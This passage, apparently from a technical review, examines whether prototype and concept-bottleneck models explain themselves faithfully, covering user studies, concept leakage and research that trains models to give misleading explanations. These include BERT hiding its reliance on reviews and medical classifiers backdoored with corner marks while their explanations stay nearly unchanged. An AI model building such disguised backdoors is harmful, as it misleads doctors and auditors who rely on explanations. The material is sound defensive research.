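These judgements would not help a user much. If a network is right 80% of the time and people respond at the ProtoPNet rates, the predictions they accept would be right about 85% of the time, and the ones they reject about 70% of the time.

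Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a claim and overlook evidence against it. Prototype explanations seem especially likely to encourage this because they present two patches as a match. The reader then looks for what the patches share, and any two pieces of bird share something, such as feathers, a curve or a patch of brown. But bias may not be the whole explanation, because the species a network confuses often look alike, so the patches for the wrong answer may really be similar.

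Another task made it harder for participants to simply agree with the network. They saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better, at 71.2%, with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network. In this test, building the explanation into the network didn't make it more useful.

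Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, or practically none. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), neither statistically significant. These p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

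### Asking whether the patches look alike

Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for covering only two prototype networks and one data set, using fine-grained ratings that people may understand differently, and showing the misleading rectangles. They also criticised it for hiding the similarity scores, which the networks use to reach their answers.

Their own study covered six prototype networks and photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They replaced the rectangles with outlines that followed the heat map and asked for choices instead of ratings. After passing a qualification test, participants saw two prototype-and-patch pairs at a time and chose the pair whose marked regions were conceptually closer. They could also answer "both" or "none".

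Participants accepted between 31.7% and 43.0% of the matches, depending on the network, with ProtoPNet at 40.4%. When they judged the prototypes alone, they accepted many more as a recognisable part of the subject, including 65.5% of ProtoPNet's and 95.2% of TesNet's. So even when a prototype clearly shows a head, the network may not match it with other heads.

The low acceptance rates may not conflict with HIVE, where people accepted most explanations, because the tasks differed. Participants in HIVE judged whether a prediction was right, while those in the later study judged the resemblance itself and had another pair for comparison. People are probably more critical when asked about the patches. The format may also have lowered the rates, because someone who finds both pairs acceptable might still choose only the better one.

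Small changes to the display could also affect how people judge a match. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts the questions of Davoodi and colleagues to electrocardiograms. Its participants saw the network's similarity score next to each match while deciding whether the match was convincing, so a high score could have influenced their answers.

Davoodi and colleagues also found an extreme case of poor matches remaining after training. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven groups of cats and dogs with just one prototype per group, even though the prototypes looked very different from the patches matched to them. To be classified correctly, a photograph only had to be closer to its own group's prototype than to the other six.

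### What people's judgements can establish

Human ratings are the right evidence on whether two patches look alike to people. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used a user study to support their finding that their network's visual concepts were more consistent across images than concepts based on language. But a rating can't show which pixels produced a score. Someone who sees two similar beaks will approve the match even if the network mostly used the rest of the photograph, as many of the transformers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested did.

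Asking people to predict what a model will do is a more demanding test. In another experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, participants correctly guessed ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time from its ten highest-scoring prototypes. But each prototype came with a confidence level and a number for its species, so people could guess well without looking at the pictures. The experiment also left out photographs for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the network's answer. The result shows only that people can follow how ProtoPNet combines its evidence.

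*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study of a program that drives a simulated racing car. The study used two groups of 25 people to compare prototype explanations, which were example situations from the game, with no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures but did not increase their reported confidence in it.

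Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) tested how much such judgements depend on whether the explanation is true. They invented the classification rule and the data, so they knew which part of each graph determined the answer. The 200 participants were split into groups, which saw highlights that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the simulated AI's answers for 20 new graphs.

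People predicted worse when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so good predictions don't prove that a person understood the rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how well they predicted only when the highlights were fully correct. This finding was exploratory and concerned highlighted graphs, not prototypes, but if it holds more widely, ratings are least informative when an explanation is partly wrong.

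## Models altered on purpose so that their explanations mislead

Baer and colleagues knew how correct their highlights were because they had invented the rule behind the answers. Nobody has such a rule for a real network, but researchers can get something similar by training the network to give misleading explanations. If the training succeeds, they know that the explanations mislead, and they can check whether the network's accuracy or the appearance of its explanations reveals this.

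Suppose a hospital trusts a model's explanations because the model is accurate, its architecture is readable and the explanations look sensible. If someone can build a model with all of these qualities whose explanations are wrong, the hospital needs better reasons to trust them. A single example is enough to show this, but it doesn't show how often explanations mislead in models that nobody has tampered with. What we can learn from it about those models depends on what the tampering changed.

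### Altered digits and hidden words

Some early work changed the inputs, not the models. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, altered handwritten digits so that two self-explaining networks gave the same answers but different explanations. In one case, a prototype network with 15 prototypes placed an unaltered 2 closest to a prototype of a 2. After the alteration, the closest prototype was a 0, but the network still answered 2.

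The changes were fairly large, up to 0.3 where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about ten times the limit that Hoffmann and colleagues later used on bird images. Zheng and colleagues trace the weakness to the step that turns the input into readable parts. The design they studied requires the weights on those parts to be stable, but not the parts themselves.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) listed words that a language network with attention weights ought not to rely on, and added a penalty to the loss that grew with the attention on those words. They chose tasks where a model could not reach full accuracy without those words.

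In one task, the network classified short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender was a useful clue. One network got 93.3% right without gender words and 96.4% with them, and it gave those words half of its attention. After training with the penalty, gender words received less than 0.01% of the attention, and accuracy was 96.7%.

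Another task gives stronger evidence because the model needed the review to answer. Each text was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty applied to attention on the entire review. BERT, a widely used language model, still judged over 90% of the reviews correctly with almost no attention on them, though it could only guess when the reviews were removed. Two smaller networks lost much of their accuracy on this task.

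Pruthi and colleagues also found how the information got through. In some networks, each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours before attention applies. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero, such a network still identified the gender of a biography's subject correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler network that couldn't mix words this way made the pronouns' vectors larger. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. The attention weights were still the multipliers in the calculation, but they no longer measured how much each word mattered.

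Three graduate students then read biographies with the models' attention highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the altered model's. They rated the altered model's highlights nearly as trustworthy as the original's, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The study was very small, though the three students agreed almost perfectly.

### Birds explained with cars

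Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, did something similar with image networks that are interpretable by construction. They started with ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer. Each prototype consists of up to four patch vectors. To compute the similarity score, ProtoViT measures how closely each of these vectors points in the same direction as a patch vector from the new photograph, then adds up the results, so a perfect match of four patches scores 4. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT has a projection step that ties every prototype to a real patch.

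The researchers trained ProtoViT to recognise 200 bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with patches from 8,144 photographs of cars, choosing the patches whose vectors were most similar to the old prototypes, and retuned the last layer. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 other species. They also tried a cruder replacement with cars, in which they chose each prototype's patch from only a small random share of the cars. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs.

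| Encoder | Original prototypes (%) | Other birds (%) | Cars (%) | Cars, cruder version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points and the smallest lost 6.7, but the explanations became absurd. One altered network's most important evidence for recognising a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. It recognised lazuli buntings, which are partly blue, by their resemblance to blue parts of cars.

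### What the car prototypes show

The prototypes may still have mattered, because the network compares vectors, not pictures. The researchers looked for car patches whose vectors were close to those of the original prototypes, and Chen and colleagues had already proved for ProtoPNet that moving the prototypes slightly leaves confident predictions unchanged. If the new vectors were close enough, the network was doing nearly the same calculation as before, with different pictures attached to the prototypes.

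The last layer may also have compensated for the change. Suppose, to simplify, that a prototype p scores a patch vector z by their dot product. With two prototypes, a species' total is

w₁(p₁ · z) + w₂(p₂ · z) = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂) · z,

so only the combined vector in brackets affects the answer. If the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are 3 and 1, the combined vector is (3, 1). The prototypes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same vector with weights 2 and 1. ProtoViT has about 2,000 prototypes and only a few hundred numbers in each patch vector, so a network this simple could exchange almost any set of prototypes for another. The real one rescales its vectors and keeps only the best match for each prototype, which limits what new weights can repair.

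The cruder replacement suggests that this limit matters. Each prototype's new vector had to come from one of only about 41 cars, so it was usually further from the old one. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 when the vector could come from any of the cars, even though the last layer was free to adjust in both cases. If the last layer could adapt to any set of similarity scores, poor matches would have done little harm. The networks with the smaller drop also had some extra training, so the matches may not explain the whole difference.

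Baniecki and Biecek write that the effects of similarity and of the last layer's weights still need to be separated. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors and retuning the last layer in the same way would be a useful test, but they don't report one. On the present evidence, the prototypes' vectors probably did matter, but the pictures meant to explain them could be almost anything.

The results with other birds support the same conclusion. For the two more accurate encoders, cars worked about as well as birds of unfamiliar species. Having four times as many car photographs to choose from may have helped, but a bird prototype's neighbours in latent space evidently include many car parts. This may be because ProtoViT's patch vectors depend heavily on the rest of the photograph, as Tomczyk and colleagues found, so a vector displayed as a headlight may encode much more than the headlight.

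Defenders of prototype networks can reply that ordinary projection uses only patches from the right species, and that anyone would notice a headlight in an explanation of a bird. The second point is weaker when the substituted patches show other birds, since a non-expert might not notice them. An auditor with the network and its training photographs could catch either substitution by recomputing the prototypes, but this would confirm only where each picture came from, not what its vector represents.

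Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" and offer no better guarantee of correctness than black boxes. Their experiment supports this only with respect to what the pictures mean. A user can still check how the altered network's scores add up to its answer, which an ordinary black box doesn't allow. Baniecki and Biecek expect the result to hold for other pairs of data sets but left this to future work.

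### A new diagnosis with nearly the same explanation

PIP-Net has no projection step, so nobody can swap its prototypes in this way. Baniecki and Biecek instead gave it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a certain mark. They used networks that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, or X-rays of bones as normal or abnormal. The mark was one of four small patterns in a corner of the image. The altered networks learned to classify unmarked images as usual and to give marked ones the opposite label.

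In the disguised version, training also used PIP-Net's own alignment loss to push the network's explanation of a marked image toward the original network's explanation of the same image without the mark. The other version, which the researchers call a red herring, dropped this requirement for marked images, so the explanation could change to support the false verdict.

| Images and encoder | Disguised: accuracy (%) | Disguised: verdicts changed (%) | Red herring: accuracy (%) | Red herring: verdicts changed (%) |
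|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3 → 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.3 → 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3 → 82.5 | 81.6 | 87.0 → 85.8 | 90.5 |
| Skin, ConvNeXt | 87.6 → 87.5 | 91.0 | 87.6 → 87.6 | 97.3 |
| Bones, ResNet-18 | 81.2 → 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 → 74.8 | 77.9 |
| Bones, ResNet-50 | 82.2 → 76.9 | 74.6 | 82.2 → 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Bones, ConvNeXt | 82.6 → 80.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 → 82.2 | 95.8 |

The accuracy figures are for unmarked images. Tests on ordinary photographs would show no meaningful change in the accuracy of the skin network with the ConvNeXt encoder, yet its prediction changed on 91% of the marked images. The bone networks were harder to alter without losing accuracy. In the disguised version, explanations differed from the original network's only about 1.3 times as much on marked images as on unmarked ones. In the red herring version, they differed 26 times as much.

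The manipulation can't be hidden completely, because PIP-Net computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the prototypes it finds. If it found the same prototypes to the same degree in two images, it would classify both the same way. But a small difference can be enough to change the result. If "benign" leads "malignant" by 5.0 to 4.8, one extra prototype that adds 0.5 to "malignant" reverses the classification. In one example from Baniecki and Biecek, a single new and plausible-looking patch accounts for most of the change. The explanation correctly includes the prototype that changed the result, but doesn't show that the encoder activated this prototype because of a mark in the corner.

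Inspecting the prototypes one by one wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the reviewer sees the patches closest to each prototype in a collection of images, none of which are marked. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when it finds no familiar prototypes, but the medical networks never abstained when the researchers showed them photographs of birds.

The attack sometimes failed, and in some of these cases the explanation highlighted the mark. It also requires control over the training, which a dishonest vendor would have but an outsider usually wouldn't. Baniecki and Biecek judged the disguise by a numerical measure and by examples, but didn't test whether doctors would be fooled by it.

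### One explanation, two answers

A model's prediction can change while its explanation stays nearly the same, partly because the explanation leaves so much out. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studied this in unaltered ProtoPNets. Its example is a network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins, but shows only the highest-scoring one. Two pictures get the same explanation, "royal penguin's beak, score 8". The network classifies the first as royal, by 115 to 47, because the other prototypes score low. It classifies the second as emperor, by 137 to 115, because two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7.

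ProtoPNet typically shows its ten highest-scoring prototypes. Soria and colleagues calculated how many it would have to show to guarantee the answer, assuming only that no hidden prototype scored higher than those shown. The average was about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. Wrong answers about birds needed more prototypes (352) than correct ones (217).

This standard is demanding because it allows combinations of hidden scores that real photographs may never produce. Ten prototypes could therefore be a good guide in practice even where they guarantee nothing. Soria and colleagues propose the longer explanations as a remedy but admit that people can hardly read them. *Beyond L2* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype designs. The guarantee is based on the latent vectors, so it would hold equally for a network with car prototypes. Unusually long explanations might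 help expose a backdoor, but the 2025 study didn't test altered networks.

### Whether named concepts resist

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models where security matters. These models have no projection step to exploit, and people have labelled the concepts in the training data. A reader can also compare a concept such as "white wing" with the photograph, whereas the meaning of a prototype is open to interpretation. The argument is reasonable, but they did not run a matching experiment on concept models.

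They also write that no work on backdoors in such models existed, but Lai, Yang and colleagues had already built some in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (2024). They altered part of the training data so that the model would predict a chosen bird species when 20 of its 116 concepts took particular values. With 2% of the data altered, the stronger of their two methods reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 80.7% to 80.3%, and those values produced the chosen species 77.7% of the time. With 10% altered, accuracy fell to 75.5% and the success rate rose to 93%. The success rate also varied greatly with the species they chose.

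These figures don't refute the case for named concepts, because the researchers wrote the 20 values directly into the concept layer. A real attacker would have to change the photograph so that the model produced those values, and Lai and colleagues treat finding such a change as a separate problem. Anyone could also see the false values and compare them with the bird.

It is less clear whether people would notice the tampering. Three computer vision experts looked at the concept values for 30 tampered and 30 clean examples and tried to pick out the tampered ones. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of tampered examples a person finds with the share of flagged examples that are tampered, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. The best score only matches what someone would get by labelling all 60 examples as tampered.

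Concept models aren't generally steadier than ordinary ones either. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a concept model and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on disturbed versions of generated bird images. The concept model changed its answer more often at every strength of disturbance, although only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler data set with ten categories, both models rarely changed their answers.

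*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes defending against backdoors by dividing the concepts into groups, training a separate classifier on each group and letting the classifiers vote. If seven classifiers agree, a backdoor that corrupts three of them can't change the result. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain number of tampered concepts. The vote protects the model's answer, as does a training penalty that *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) tried on 15 bird species. Neither defence checks whether the model's value for "olive eyes" depends on the colour of the bird's eyes.

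## How concept scores come to carry the answer

A model's value for "olive eyes" can depend on more than a bird's eyes even if nobody has tampered with the model. The value is usually a score such as 0.83, which people read as the model's confidence that the eyes are olive. Through leakage, the exact size of that score may also come to carry other information that helps identify the species.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

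Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck, in which one network, the encoder, computes the concept scores and another, the label predictor, turns them into an answer. They trained the pair in three ways and compared the results with those of an ordinary network that has no concepts. The knee error in the table is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3.

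| Training | Encoder learns from | Label predictor learns from | Birds misidentified (%) | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept values | 24.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Concept labels | The encoder's scores | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Joint | Concept labels and answers | The encoder's scores | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | Answers | No concepts | 17.5 | 0.441 |

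Leakage raises accuracy only if the scores contain extra information about the answer and the label predictor has learned to use it. Joint training encourages both. In sequential training, the encoder is trained only to predict the concepts, but the label predictor can still learn to use any extra information that happens to be in the scores. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn to use extra information in the scores.

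The form of the scores also matters. A model with soft concepts passes on probabilities or logits, which are unbounded numbers that a standard formula converts into probabilities. A model with hard concepts rounds each score to yes or no before passing it on.

### What a small change in a score is worth

Suppose a bird has a white wing, and the model gives that concept a score of 0.9. The usual concept loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score, here 0.105. Lowering the score to 0.8 raises this loss to 0.223. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the change adds only about 0.0012 to the total loss.

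Suppose the label predictor has learned to associate a score near 0.8 with this species and a score near 0.9 with another white-winged species. If lowering the score raises the probability of the correct species from 0.60 to 0.61, the loss on the answer falls by 0.0165, about fourteen times the increase in the concept loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score. The concept still counts as correctly predicted, because 0.8 is above 0.5.

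A larger λ penalizes leakage more heavily but doesn't eliminate the incentive for it. Suppose the wing is partly hidden, and 80% of birds in such photographs have white wings. The average concept loss is then lowest at a score of 0.8 and almost flat around that point. A score of 0.82 raises the loss by about 0.0013 and a score of 0.81 by about 0.0003, so halving the deviation cuts the increase to about a quarter. The benefit to the answer shrinks only by about half. For any finite λ, some small deviation therefore lowers the total loss if it helps the answer at all.

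Small deviations can hold a lot of information. A score that somebody reports to two decimals, and that must exceed 0.5 to count as a yes, can still take 50 values, from 0.51 to 1.00. That is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Two such scores have 2,500 combinations, more than enough to name any of 200 bird species, which takes 7.6 bits. A hard concept has one bit, and its own meaning already uses it up. (That bit can still come to stand for the wrong thing, which is a separate problem.)

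These figures are upper limits because an encoder's scores vary with lighting and pose, so a label predictor couldn't reliably distinguish all 50 values. But the bird model has 112 concepts and computes each score to many more than two decimal places.

### One concept doing the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee x-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck at a time. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the concept's true value, as recorded by a radiologist.

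Predicting the grade from the true value of the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, which was supposed to use only its estimate of that concept, had an error of 0.44. Across the ten concepts, the true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The independently trained models had errors close to those for the true values, between 0.58 and 0.79, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which has no bottleneck, had an error of 0.441, so the best jointly trained one-concept model predicted the grade as well as that network did.

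Margeloiu and colleagues do not report concept errors for the one-concept models. Some of these models may have lost accuracy on the concept while learning to predict the grade, which a check of concept accuracy would reveal. Either way, a doctor who saw a single unit labeled with a clinical finding would be wrong to think that the finding explained the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, a post-hoc method that estimates which pixels affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so the loss on the answer can't be the only cause. The labels may also contribute, because Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give all birds of a species the same concept labels. An encoder that recognises the species from its head can therefore predict the leg colour without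 using the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency maps may be poorly suited to concept models.

### Irrelevant concepts that predict the answer

Leakage can occur even with sequential training, in which the encoder never learns from the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and their only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They then removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so predictions from these concepts should have been 50% accurate, but they were 69% accurate.

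The extra accuracy came from how far below 0.5 the scores were. Suppose nines, which can look like fours, get a score of 0.03 for "is a four", while zeros get 0.001. Both scores correctly indicate that the digit isn't a four, but a label predictor can learn that 0.03 suggests an odd digit and 0.001 an even one. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two concept scores correlated with the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67). That direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

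In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test comparing soft with hard concepts. Accuracy was 67% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones, which is no better than chance. The useful information was therefore in the size of the scores.

Even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and defined each "concept" by which side of a boundary an image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, a sequentially trained model classified digits as odd or even with 92% accuracy using soft scores and 78% using hard ones. A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The study didn't train a model with meaningful concepts on the same digits, so we can't say whether the random ones would have matched them. Still,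 the result shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a model's concepts are related to its task.

Hard concepts also have a limit, because a hundred yes-or-no answers can describe an image in some detail even if no person would recognise any of the questions.

Another of their experiments left out a concept that the task required. The data had three independent quantities, x, y and z, and the answer was yes if at least two were positive. The model had concepts only for the signs of x and y. When these signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on z, and a model that has only the two signs must guess. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%, but jointly trained models exceeded 90% because each of their two concept scores had come to carry information about z.

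### Measuring the excess

Information theory gives leakage a precise definition. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Let C be a concept's true value, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a score is more informative about the answer than the concept itself is:

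I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Leakage between concepts occurs when the scores for two concepts are more informative about each other than the true concepts are:

I(Ĉ₁; Ĉ₂) > I(C₁; C₂).

In the digit experiment, the true concept labels were always no, so they contained 0 bits of information about whether the digit was odd. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits, so the two concept scores together must have contained at least that much information about the answer.

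Parisini and colleagues turn each definition into a score between 0 and 1. For task leakage, they take the difference between the two sides, divide it by the total uncertainty about the answer, and average over all concepts. They count negative differences as zero.

They wanted to know whether these scores measure something that accuracy doesn't, so they looked for pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy but different amounts of leakage. The table shows three such pairs, trained on artificial data sets. The last column gives the number of points by which each model falls short of a label predictor trained on true values when every concept score is replaced with the true value.

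| Data set and model | Concepts right (%) | Answers right (%) | Shortfall with true concepts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| TabularToy, logits, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

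Both 3dshapes models got every concept and every answer right, so checking accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. But the one with the smaller λ depended on the exact sizes of its scores and failed when true values replaced them. The leakage scores correctly identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

Across eight data sets, including ones on birds and skin lesions, the correlation between task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage between concepts was usually a weaker predictor.

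Taking a difference can hide leakage, because a score that represents its concept poorly loses some information about the answer, and this loss can cancel out information that has leaked in. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) avoids this by measuring I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information about the answer that all the scores together add once the true concepts are known. The paper estimates this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well they predict the answer.

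On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the leakage estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount. Some were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information and indicates estimation error. The measure's reliability on photographs remains uncertain because most of the tests used artificial data.

### Why some models leak more

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to compare possible causes of leakage. Leakage was highest when λ was small. It fell as λ rose but never reached zero, as one would expect if training barely penalizes small deviations. With λ above about 10, training sometimes gave the answer too little weight, and leakage could rise again.

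Models that passed concept scores forward as logits leaked more than those that passed them as probabilities, and increasing λ reduced their leakage less. A logit has no upper limit, so it can carry more distinctions that don't affect whether the concept counts as present.

Missing concepts also increased leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed enough concepts that the remaining ones allowed accuracies of only 66% to 84%, even with their true values. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

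The remaining cause is awkward for designers, because it comes from an effort to make models more readable. Many choose a label predictor that simply adds up weighted concept scores, since people can follow a sum. If the real relationship isn't a sum, the encoder can make up for this by distorting the scores. For example, suppose the answer should be yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of two hard concepts can compute this, but a sum of soft scores can:

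| Concepts present | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and answering yes whenever the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right. But the encoder has already detected that both concepts are present and lowered their scores to 0.60 so that the sum gives the right answer, so those scores don't reflect doubt about the concepts. In 7 of 9 comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the label predictor was a weighted sum and the true relationship was not.

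### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy is to train the two networks independently and pass only hard concepts from the first to the second. In Koh and colleagues' results, independent training alone raised error by about four percentage points on the bird task and very little on the knee task. Their concept sets were nearly complete, though, and error rises much more when important concepts are missing.

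Rounding also discards uncertainty, which can be useful. If a doctor can't tell whether an x-ray shows a bone spur, a yes or no hides that uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues try to preserve it without leakage. They run the encoder many times with a different random set of its units switched off, round each result to yes or no, and use the share of yes results as the score. When an image is far from the boundary between yes and no, every result is the same, so its exact distance from the boundary no longer affects the score.

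Rounding the concept scores before averaging them raised accuracy from 52% with ordinary hard concepts to 95% on artificial data in which doubt about the concept was a clue to the answer. In the digit test, where accuracy above chance would indicate leakage, accuracy stayed at 50%. When the scores were averaged without rounding, the leakage returned and accuracy was 65%. Lockhart and colleagues trained the encoder separately from the label predictor, so we don't know whether a jointly trained model would learn to exploit the rounded scores.

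Making the scores uncorrelated doesn't stop them from carrying information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a design that does this and could still predict each concept from the parts of the model reserved for the others. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still closely related. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have a correlation of zero, even though x determines x².

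Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, think the usual training objective is at fault because it requires each score to encode its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

One method penalises a concept score for carrying information beyond whether the concept is present. The encoder's internal value for a yes-or-no concept should be 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from that target. Training also adds random noise to the value, with a standard deviation of 1, so the label predictor can't rely on small differences.

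To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties of the images from the concept set. They then measured how much the model's internal values reduced uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with the strongest version of the penalty.

| Images | Uncertainty removed (%) | Answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
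| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

On MPI3D, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy depended on leaked information. Without it, the concepts supported about 25% accuracy. Two designs based on hard concepts reached about 24% on the same task, which suggests that the penalty removed the leakage rather than the concepts. The drop is an extreme case because the researchers deliberately gave these models concepts that contain little information about the answer.

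The bird and animal models lost only a few points of accuracy, because their concepts describe the answer much better. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still hard to remove completely for highly varied images. They also argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, since the concepts alone could never have justified that accuracy.

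### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, rejects that last argument. Few real concept sets are complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every feature that will matter. Even models that use concept sets generated by language models are usually less accurate than an ordinary network. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the missing information has to reach the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore thinks the useful question is whether a model can leak information without losing what people want from concepts.

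Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose we can divide the model's internal values into a part for each concept, which changes when a person intervenes, and a residual part R, which doesn't. Sufficiency requires R to contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. With X for the input, this means

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation requires that the information a concept contributes to the answer is stored in that concept's own part of the representation. Intervening on a concept then changes only that concept's contribution.

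To train for this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second copy of the loss on the answer, computed after replacing all concept scores with their true values. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C and R are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix the first term on the right, so the encoder can lower the loss only by putting more useful information into R. The same loss term trains the label predictor to respond correctly to true concept values. It doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training will tend to produce it, because using a concept's value where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding the concept again somewhere else.

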